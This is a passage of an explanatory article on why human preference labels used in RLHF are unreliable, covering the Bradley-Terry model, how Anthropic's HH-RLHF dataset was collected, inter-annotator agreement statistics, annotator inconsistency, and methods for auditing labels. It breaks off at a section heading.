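# Why human preference labels for RLHF are unreliable, and how to find the causes

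## What a preference label is and how it can be unreliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read a prompt and two responses and record which is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce responses the second model scores highly. OpenAI set the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known later that year. RLHF suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact or usefulness.

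A preference label is a record of which of two responses a person preferred. The prompt (often a whole conversation) and the two responses form a preference pair, and the person who judges them is an annotator. The response labeled as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Many preference labels are unreliable, meaning they are a poor guide to which response is better, or for whom it is better.

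### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting preference labels and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the written instructions and sample answers that the AI company Anthropic gave its annotators. In one sample, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. In one possible answer, the assistant states an invented price as fact, $317 for 8 October. In another, it admits that it has no live information, recommends a search engine and guesses a few hundred dollars. The instructions class the invented price as a terrible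 response and the honest guess as a great one, although the great one also says the cities are about two thousand miles apart, when the distance is nearer seven hundred. An annotator comparing the two should pick the honest guess, and the mileage error does not make that label wrong. As Lambert points out, a chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

Anthropic's annotators answered on an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. An even number of steps leaves no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Some other interfaces allow a tie. Before training, developers usually reduce the answer to a single bit recording which response won, which discards the annotator's reasons and doubts.

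Developers then train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Using all the pairs together, they adjust the reward model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

In the last step the language model writes fresh responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

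average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. No annotator looks at the fresh responses. The label on the Dallas flight affects them only through the score, and it can affect answers to quite different questions, about hotel prices or train times, if the reward model has picked up a general advantage for admitting ignorance. An error in the label can travel the same way.

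Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the same labels without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The common choice, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a ranking model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

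P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, response A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If the model scores the honest flight answer 2 points higher than the other and the label marks it as preferred, the loss is about 0.13. If the label marks the other answer, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

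Anyone who uses this formula assumes that each response to a given prompt has one score and that people's choices depart from it only at random. They also assume that the score is the same for everyone, since the formula has no term for the annotator. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists a broader assumption behind reward models, that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values.

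The formula can still predict labels well. Bai and colleagues compared the win rates it implies with their annotators' choices and found a very close match for reward models trained on helpfulness alone. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. But this comparison only tests predictions about annotators on average, so a correct forecast that 70% of labels will favour response A doesn't explain why the other 30% won't.

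### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Much of what researchers know about unreliable labels comes from one public dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic. Their annotators were crowdworkers hired through the online labour markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data.

Each annotator held a typed conversation with a language model. At each of the model's turns, the annotator saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so an early choice affected the prompts in later comparisons.

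The task came in two versions. For the helpful part, annotators asked for assistance with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, so harmlessness training treats the response they rejected as the better one. This design also made the conversations more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to let annotators steer conversations towards the better response. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

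Anthropic deliberately left it largely to the annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that data from a large, varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. The longer instructions for the helpful task did include worked examples, warnings about invented facts, and the question of whether the assistant had helped as a friend or a subject expert would. The instruction for weighing one quality against another was to "use your overall judgment".

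The researchers did little quality control. They spot-checked the labelers' writing because they expected good writers to be good judges too, but they did not screen anyone based on their labels. When they later compared some of the labels with their own choices, they agreed with only about 63% of them.

The instructions for the helpful task told annotators to use the buttons towards the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, and the researchers then discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference. That filter depends on annotators marking near-ties as such. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) still found pairs in the dataset with two harmful or two useless responses, and attributed the arbitrary labels to the lack of a "both are bad" option.

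### Four things that look like noise

Suppose 100 annotators label one pair of responses and 70 of them choose response A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels scores A higher than the other response by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. At least four different causes could have produced this split, and the score difference would be the same for each.

Perhaps A is better by everyone's standards and 30 people got it wrong because they skimmed, misread the question or trusted a claim they should have checked. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying is not helpful, yet the annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Presumably most of them would have changed their minds if they had clicked the links. A label is wrong if the annotator would take it back after being shown what they missed.

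It is also possible that nobody made a mistake, and 70 people want one thing from an assistant while 30 want another. Showing them the pair again, or explaining it better, would not change the split. In *Position*, a paper that applies survey research to RLHF, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of disagreement from differences in how people understand the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They regard this as a fault in the question, which the task's designers should fix, and use the term "preference" only when people understood the question the same way and still wanted different things. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they want support.

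A third possibility is that the disagreement comes mostly from individual annotators being inconsistent. If the same 100 people are asked again next month, 70 may still choose A, but not the same 70. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to Philip Converse, who showed in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey question on several political issues were only weakly related over time. Later psychologists found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who picks A in three contexts out of four still has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. They object to training on a choice when the person has no view at all, or when the choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

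Finally, the two responses may be equally good or equally bad, but the annotator still has to choose one. People forced to choose tend to rely on some detail that has little to do with quality. If most annotators share a habit, such as favouring the longer text, their labels can easily split 70 to 30, whereas random guessing would split them about evenly.

Several of these causes can affect the same pair, or even one person's choice, but they still need separating because a fix for one can make another worse. The standard advice is to collect more labels and go with the majority. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong response by mistake, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single annotator. But if 30% of annotators have a settled preference for B and the rest prefer A, the majority will still choose A about 84% of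 the time, and the vote will remove a real minority preference from the data without correcting any mistakes. When two responses are equally harmful, an odd number of votes will always produce a winner, which the reward model then learns to score above the loser. And if people's choices depend on the order of the responses, collecting a hundred more labels in the same order will only make the error look more certain.

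The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Wrong labels need to be corrected or removed. Real differences between people are informative, so a developer should keep them, either by modelling groups separately or by asking who the user is. If people would not repeat their judgments, the question needs improving or the labels should get less weight in training. If neither response in a pair is better, the correct label is "neither", and the annotator needs a way to give it. Yeh and colleagues traced the unreliable labels in HH-RLHF to six sources and also conclude that each source may need its own treatment.

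HH-RLHF is of little use for telling the causes apart. Each pair normally has only one label, from the person who held the conversation, so the data cannot show even whether labelers disagree. Finding out requires collecting new labels for the same pairs.

### Where human labels still count in 2026

Developers now use two cheaper signals alongside human labels. The first is AI feedback, in which a language model instead of a person picks the better response. Lambert (November 2026 edition) says a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs under a cent. The second is an automatic check, which rewards a model when, for instance, its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These checks are more reliable than anyone's preference, but they only work where a program can recognise success.

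That leaves the questions on which people differ. Safety training raises one, because no program can settle how much harm is too much. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early use of AI feedback for safety from 2022, has a model compare responses against written principles. Researchers still collect people's judgments of harm, though, and PluriHarms, one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examine, is from 2026. Personalisation depends on human labels almost by definition, and it also requires users to have stable preferences. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the routine scoring, while people supply the reference labels and vote on public sites such as Arena, where visitors compare pairs of anonymous models. Leading developers don't disclose how they mix human and AI labels in training, but Lambert reports that they still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

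Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. His book also lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway human annotators, so "little bias" seems generous. The noise may also be getting more concentrated in human labels, because some recent pipelines send easy pairs to an AI judge and reserve the hard ones for people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts that the original RLHF design also gave annotators the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most. If people increasingly label close and contested pairs, a larger share of their labels will probably be of the kinds that are hardest to interpret.

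## Measuring agreement between annotators and within one annotator

When two people label the same pairs, the simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of pairs on which they choose the same response. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people choosing by coin toss would agree on half the pairs on average. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that corrects for chance. Several such statistics are common, and the same labels can look much more reliable on one than on another.

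### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each chose the options at their usual rates without looking at the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. If each chooses response A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. If each chooses A 80% of the time, they would both choose A by chance in 64% of pairs and both choose B in 4%. Chance agreement is then 68%, and kappa falls to 0.05/0.32, or 0.16.

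The same set of labels can give different values of kappa, depending on how the analyst records each choice. In a hypothetical comparison between a new model and an old one, each annotator prefers the new model 80% of the time, and the software shuffles which response appears on the left. Kappa is 0.16 if the analyst records each choice as "new" or "old", but 0.46 if the analyst records it as "left" or "right", since each side wins about half the time.

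Two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa if almost all the items get the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 of the test pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their kappa was 0 because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have matched the other annotator just as often. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found milder versions of this mismatch wherever one label was much more common than the rest. In such cases, a low kappa is weak evidence that the annotators were careless.

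Fleiss's kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. The analyst calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item (one in three if the vote is two to one), averages these shares over the dataset, and estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels.

Both of these measures count every disagreement as equally bad. On a graded scale, analysts often prefer quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), answers of −3 and 3 are six steps apart and get a penalty of 36. Answers of −1 and 1 get a penalty of 4, and so do answers of 1 and 3, even though 1 and 3 favour the same response. Of these two pairs, only −1 and 1 contradict each other once developers reduce the labels to a winner and a loser. A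 dataset can therefore have a high weighted kappa and still contain many contradictory binary labels.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the analyst chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs from dementia-care dialogues, and reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.59 for the same labels. It used ordinal alpha, which ranks a tie between a win for one option and a win for the other, so a tie against a win counts as a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins. That probably explains most of the gap between the two numbers. Both count as "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) under a convention that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though its cut-offs are arbitrary.

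### From agreement to error rates

What an auditor really wants to know is how often the labels are wrong. Percent agreement gives an answer if every pair has one better response and both annotators find it, independently, with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives q of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. (A q of 0.16 fits equally well, and only the assumption that people do better than chance rules it out.)

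The calculation fails when people's preferences truly differ. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random will again agree on 73% of the pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Or suppose everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73% (46% plus half of 54%), but an accuracy of 84% doesn't describe any of the pairs.

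Shared mistakes distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Two annotators who trust the same dead web link agree, but both are wrong.

Having the same annotators label the same items again helps separate some of these cases. If all the disagreement comes from independent slips, annotators will match their own earlier labels only 73% of the time, the same rate at which they match another annotator's. If it comes from settled differences between annotators, they will repeat their own labels almost every time. The gap between self-consistency and agreement with others therefore roughly measures how much annotators really differ, although it can't reveal a mistake that the same person would make twice.

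### Agreement figures for preference datasets

The best-known agreement rates date from 2022. OpenAI reported that the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that labelers in a separate group did so about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which would be a kappa of only 0.26 if both options were equally common. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reported close to 80% agreement among its human annotators on 300 pairs, with ties allowed.

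Two larger datasets show how much disagreement aggregated labels can hide. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators, who scored each response separately for helpfulness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual annotations behind both datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone had marked a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, mostly because of factors such as response style and unclear prompts. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator clearly preferred one response and at least one other clearly preferred the alternative.

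The kappa for HelpSteer2 depends heavily on which annotations the analyst keeps. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores were too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

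In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure on more than 40,000 pairs and recruited specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. They attribute their annotators' high agreement to recruitment, quality control and this filtering.

| Labels | Quadratically weighted kappa | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.268 | All four annotators |
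| HelpSteer2, difference between the two helpfulness scores | 0.389 | Includes pairs that the public release left out for high disagreement |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores at first | 0.465 | Initial annotations |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores as released | 0.791 | About half of all annotations |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences | 0.890 | The three closest annotations per pair, minus pairs with a wide spread |

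Keeping only the annotations closest to each other raises measured agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them must match, so keeping three matching votes per pair produces perfect agreement. The effect is the same but weaker on a six-step scale. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore measures how consistent the released labels are, and does not show that its annotators agreed more than MultiPref's, whose agreement was 0.268. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotations may spread widely because the task was too subjective or because annotators missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of pair without distinguishing between them.

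Agreement also depends on how the interface handles ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs and excluded the one who agreed least with the others. The remaining five reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. An interface that forced a choice would have recorded those ties as wins. When two annotators both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

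### Single ratings against pairwise choices

Developers collect comparisons partly because they believe people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to score each one. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this on 720 items from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. The annotators were 33 graduate students in computer science. Two of them judged each item, each using both formats at different times. In one format, they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or they chose neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

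Dsouza and Kovatchev found a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for pairwise choices, so pairwise choices were no more reliable than single ratings. When they removed the items with the widest disagreements, roughly a tenth of the data, both figures rose to at least 0.70.

The two formats produced disagreement on mostly different items. An item counted as ambiguous if its annotators were three or more points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a little over 0.1 for unrelated sets of that size. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on how the question is asked than on the item, but their design doesn't quite establish this. With only two annotators per item, a wide gap is partly chance, so a second round of pairwise choices on the same items might also have produced a different set of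 ambiguous items. They would have needed to repeat one format to find out.

Their data also allow a rough comparison of self-consistency with agreement between people. When they converted the single ratings into preferences, a student's two answers for the same item matched exactly 60% of the time, while two different students making pairwise choices matched 59% of the time. Kappa shows a bigger difference (0.50 within a person, 0.40 between people), so the students probably had some stable differences in preference, but much of the disagreement seems to come from individual students' inconsistency. The change of format may account for part of that inconsistency.

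### Asking the same person again

Few researchers have asked annotators to repeat exactly the same comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 10 people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of the choices they had originally rated "much better", but only 59% (17 of 29) of those they had rated "slightly better". Answering "about the same" the second time counted as a failure to repeat, so not all of the remaining 32% were reversals. The sample is tiny, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

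A larger project compared people's ratings with their rankings from the same sitting. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a hidden score from 1 to 100. Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them to talk to four models at once, then rate and rank the conversations. In 68.8% of trials, the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

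The same people were far more stable about their general wishes. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, endorsing one's own old statement is easier than reproducing a judgment unprompted, and almost half of them chose to edit the text. Even so, people can apparently hold steady views about what an assistant should be like while wavering over which of two answers is better.

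### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of inconsistency, namely that many labels may record no preference at all. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it. It carries no information about what the person values.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot. It carries some information, but another occasion or wording may produce a different answer.
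- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, for example when the annotator misunderstood the task or didn't read the response.
- A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, though it may still be weakly formed.

To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a person answers consistently later, with different wording, with the responses in a different order, and on other items that involve the same value. They associate instability over time mainly with non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording mainly with constructed preferences. None of these checks can catch an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

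Among repeated items in PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most striking non-attitude, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a reply to "Hello" that greets the user and offers help. They classified one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. When a model just repeated the user's question, someone scored the response 47 and 1, presumably because they didn't read it on one of the two occasions.

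The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but this doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in general, because all 44 cases were selected for having scores that differed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate from such a sample. Their figures for inconsistency in PRISM as a whole are hard to reconcile. At the same similarity threshold, they report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in one count and 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) in another.

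They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the classification, and that all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and the like were non-attitudes. But they had used the type of content to classify the cases, along with their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They had already decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they were bound to find non-attitudes there.

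PRISM was also not designed as a retest. In turns after the first, participants rated two responses from the same model together, and responses as short as a thank-you could easily be identical. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be identical responses that a person rated within the same minute. Rating them differently would still be inconsistent, but it would tell us little about whether opinions last.

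### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to test whether people rate the same request differently when its wording changes. In *PluriHarms*, the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar ones, which gave them seven pairs. They judged three of these pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Across those three pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

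In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse than the other, and 7.9% of the ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One person rated a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret reversals like this as non-attitudes, since even a person weighing different considerations should have rated the two prompts in the expected order.

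Seven pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so people may have seen a real difference between them. In another "equivalent" pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps. The third pair concerns the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Both prompts averaged about 6 out of 100, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. People may be consistent about harmless questions, but ratings so close to the end of a scale also have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

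### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently, without repeated or reworded items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much that person's ratings varied across randomly chosen sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme were as scattered as their ratings in general.

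A reliable annotator can have a high ratio. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95 will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one.

Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more lenient. Some of that gap could come from the scale's upper limit, since people who score harmful prompts close to 100 can't vary much on them. Their abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the body of the paper gives it as the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as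 much, between six and seven points.

The flipped labels come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they reached 18.6%. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, and only the sum of the two counts comes close, at 18.7%. By design, nearly two-thirds of the PluriHarms prompts also come from the middle of the harm range, where a small change in the panel can change the majority. Finding out how many of the flips are due to inconsistency would require comparing them with the flips from dropping a random half of the annotators.

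The result is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to clean a dataset by removing less consistent annotators. If those annotators are also more lenient, removing them makes the labels stricter and may discard some real differences of opinion about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

### The objection from inattention

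Ghafouri and colleagues argue that boredom and careless clicking do not explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. Inconsistency also varies with wording and type of content, which they would not expect if it were only random error. They found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so it does not seem to come from one identifiable group.

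This is a good reply to the claim that a few careless people cause the problem, but it is less convincing against the claim that momentary lapses do. An attentive person can still lose focus when rating a greeting, and a careless score would look exactly like a non-attitude. The link with content doesn't rule out lapses either, because annotators may be more careless with dull items. The distinction hardly matters for the greeting, since its scores are useless for training either way. It matters more for the reactor prompts, because an annotator who gave a 0 after misreading would correct it if asked.

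Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including repeats from the start. Each annotator would see 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a job with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, they calculate that 5% repetition costs $250. That is cheap, but 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Someone who would repeat 75% of their choices in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95%. Pooling the repeats across all annotators gives a much better estimate of how stable the labels in the whole dataset are.

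## Re-labelling a sample to audit a dataset

To find bad labels in a finished dataset, auditors draw a sample of preference pairs, judge each pair again and compare their judgments with the original labels. Agreement statistics can't identify the bad labels because they only measure how often people differ. Re-judging is slow, so most audits cover a small part of the data or use a language model as the judge, and both shortcuts affect what the resulting percentages mean.

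### How to run an audit

To find out how many labels are bad, auditors need a random sample, in which every pair has the same chance of selection. A random sample may contain only a handful of suspicious pairs, so auditors who want to know why labels go bad can over-sample those. One sample can serve both purposes if the auditors record each pair's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. In HH-RLHF, they should also take only one comparison per conversation, because four bad labels by the same annotator in one conversation are weaker evidence than four from different conversations.

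A short program can find and remove some faulty pairs before anyone starts reading. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found 548 pairs with two identical responses and 54 with an empty response among 76,256 training pairs from HH-RLHF.

The auditors should not see the original label, and the software should shuffle the order of the responses, because people who know which response won can usually find a way to justify that choice.

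Auditors also need to answer the same question as the original annotators. For the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the annotators were asked only which response was more harmful. Suppose one response is gibberish and the other is a sensible answer with one insulting remark. An auditor who picks the better response overall may well choose the sensible one. That choice would contradict the original label, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone made a mistake.

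Auditors should be able to answer "both good" or "both bad" as well as pick a winner. Otherwise they have to choose arbitrarily between similar responses, as the original annotators did, and about half of the original labels on those pairs will look like errors. However, when two responses are both harmful, one can still be clearly worse, and an answer of "both bad" doesn't record which. Asking separately which response is better and whether either is acceptable would avoid this.

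Each auditor then writes down a reason for every verdict before seeing anyone else's. Without the reasons, a label given because someone missed a dead web link looks the same as one given because they prefer long answers.

At least three auditors should judge each pair, so that two matching answers can make a majority. Three people with four options can still give three different answers, and Yeh and colleagues recorded such pairs as "uncertain". A majority can also easily arise by chance. Three people choosing at random among four options would reach a majority on five pairs out of eight, and on 16% of all pairs that majority would favour the rejected response. Auditors should therefore keep the individual votes, so that readers can tell a unanimous verdict from a vote of two to one.

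Auditors' own mistakes usually make a dataset look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the auditors' majority verdict is also wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels. The auditors will then disagree with 18% of the labels, but only half of those labels will be wrong. The auditors will have misjudged the rest.

### Experts or people like the original annotators

Experts are better than crowdworkers at catching mistakes because they can check claims, run code, and spend ten minutes on a pair that a crowdworker had to judge in one. When a question has a right answer, an expert who disagrees with the label is probably correct.

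An expert's preference has no special authority on tone, humour or acceptable risk. A few researchers from one laboratory are also likely to resemble each other more than they resemble the model's users. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, judged responses from HH-RLHF themselves and reached only moderate agreement, which they attribute partly to the judges' demographic characteristics. In one response, the assistant wished that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational. One judge called this harmful and another found it acceptable, and more expertise would not obviously have settled their disagreement.

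Auditors who resemble the original annotators can show whether a label is typical of that group. But they are likely to repeat its mistakes.

Using both kinds of auditor on the same pairs would separate some of these cases. When the experts disagree with a label, people like the original annotators could read the experts' reason and choose again. If they changed their minds, that would suggest the label was a mistake. If they made the same choice again, that would suggest their preferences really do differ from the experts'. None of the HH-RLHF audits below included this step.

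### The audit by Yeh and colleagues

The audit behind the six sources of unreliability covered 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. Three members of the research group each judged every pair, for a total of 480 annotations. They chose one of the two responses, "both good" or "both bad", and gave written reasons.

The auditors' Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, which means two of them would have agreed on about 60% of pairs if they had used all four answers equally often. By majority vote, they judged the rejected response better in 25% of pairs and both responses bad in another 25%. They therefore upheld the original label in at most half of the pairs, and in fewer if they judged any of the rest "both good" or "uncertain".

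Because of how the researchers chose the 160 pairs, the audit doesn't show that a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong.

### Screening with a committee of reward models

Before sampling, Yeh and colleagues ran eight publicly available reward models on the whole dataset. They selected the models for their scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. A model agrees with the human label if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The number of models that agree measures how strongly this reward-model committee supports the label.

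The researchers sorted the pairs into four groups by how much the committee agreed with the human label. From least to most agreement, the groups contained 7.11%, 18.66%, 37.16% and 37.07% of the dataset. The screening was cheap compared with human labour, since seven of the models could each process all of HH-RLHF on a single graphics processor within five hours, and the largest needed 20 hours.

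Seven of the eight models are built on either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and six were trained partly on the same dataset of AI feedback, UltraFeedback. They are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote against a label is much weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Eight independent models that were each right 75% of the time would all reject a correct label only about once in 65,000 pairs.

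At least five of the models had also been trained partly on HH-RLHF, the dataset they were used to check. A model may have memorised some of the wrong labels, and it would then mark them as correct. If annotators made the same kind of mistake often enough, the models may have learned it as a rule.

The committee is also weakest on difficult pairs. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, all eight models ranked the better response higher at least 96% of the time. On its hard chat questions, their scores ranged from 51%, which is near chance, to 77%. Human labels are probably least reliable on difficult pairs too, so when the committee is split, the pair may just be hard.

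### Why 25% is not an estimate for the whole dataset

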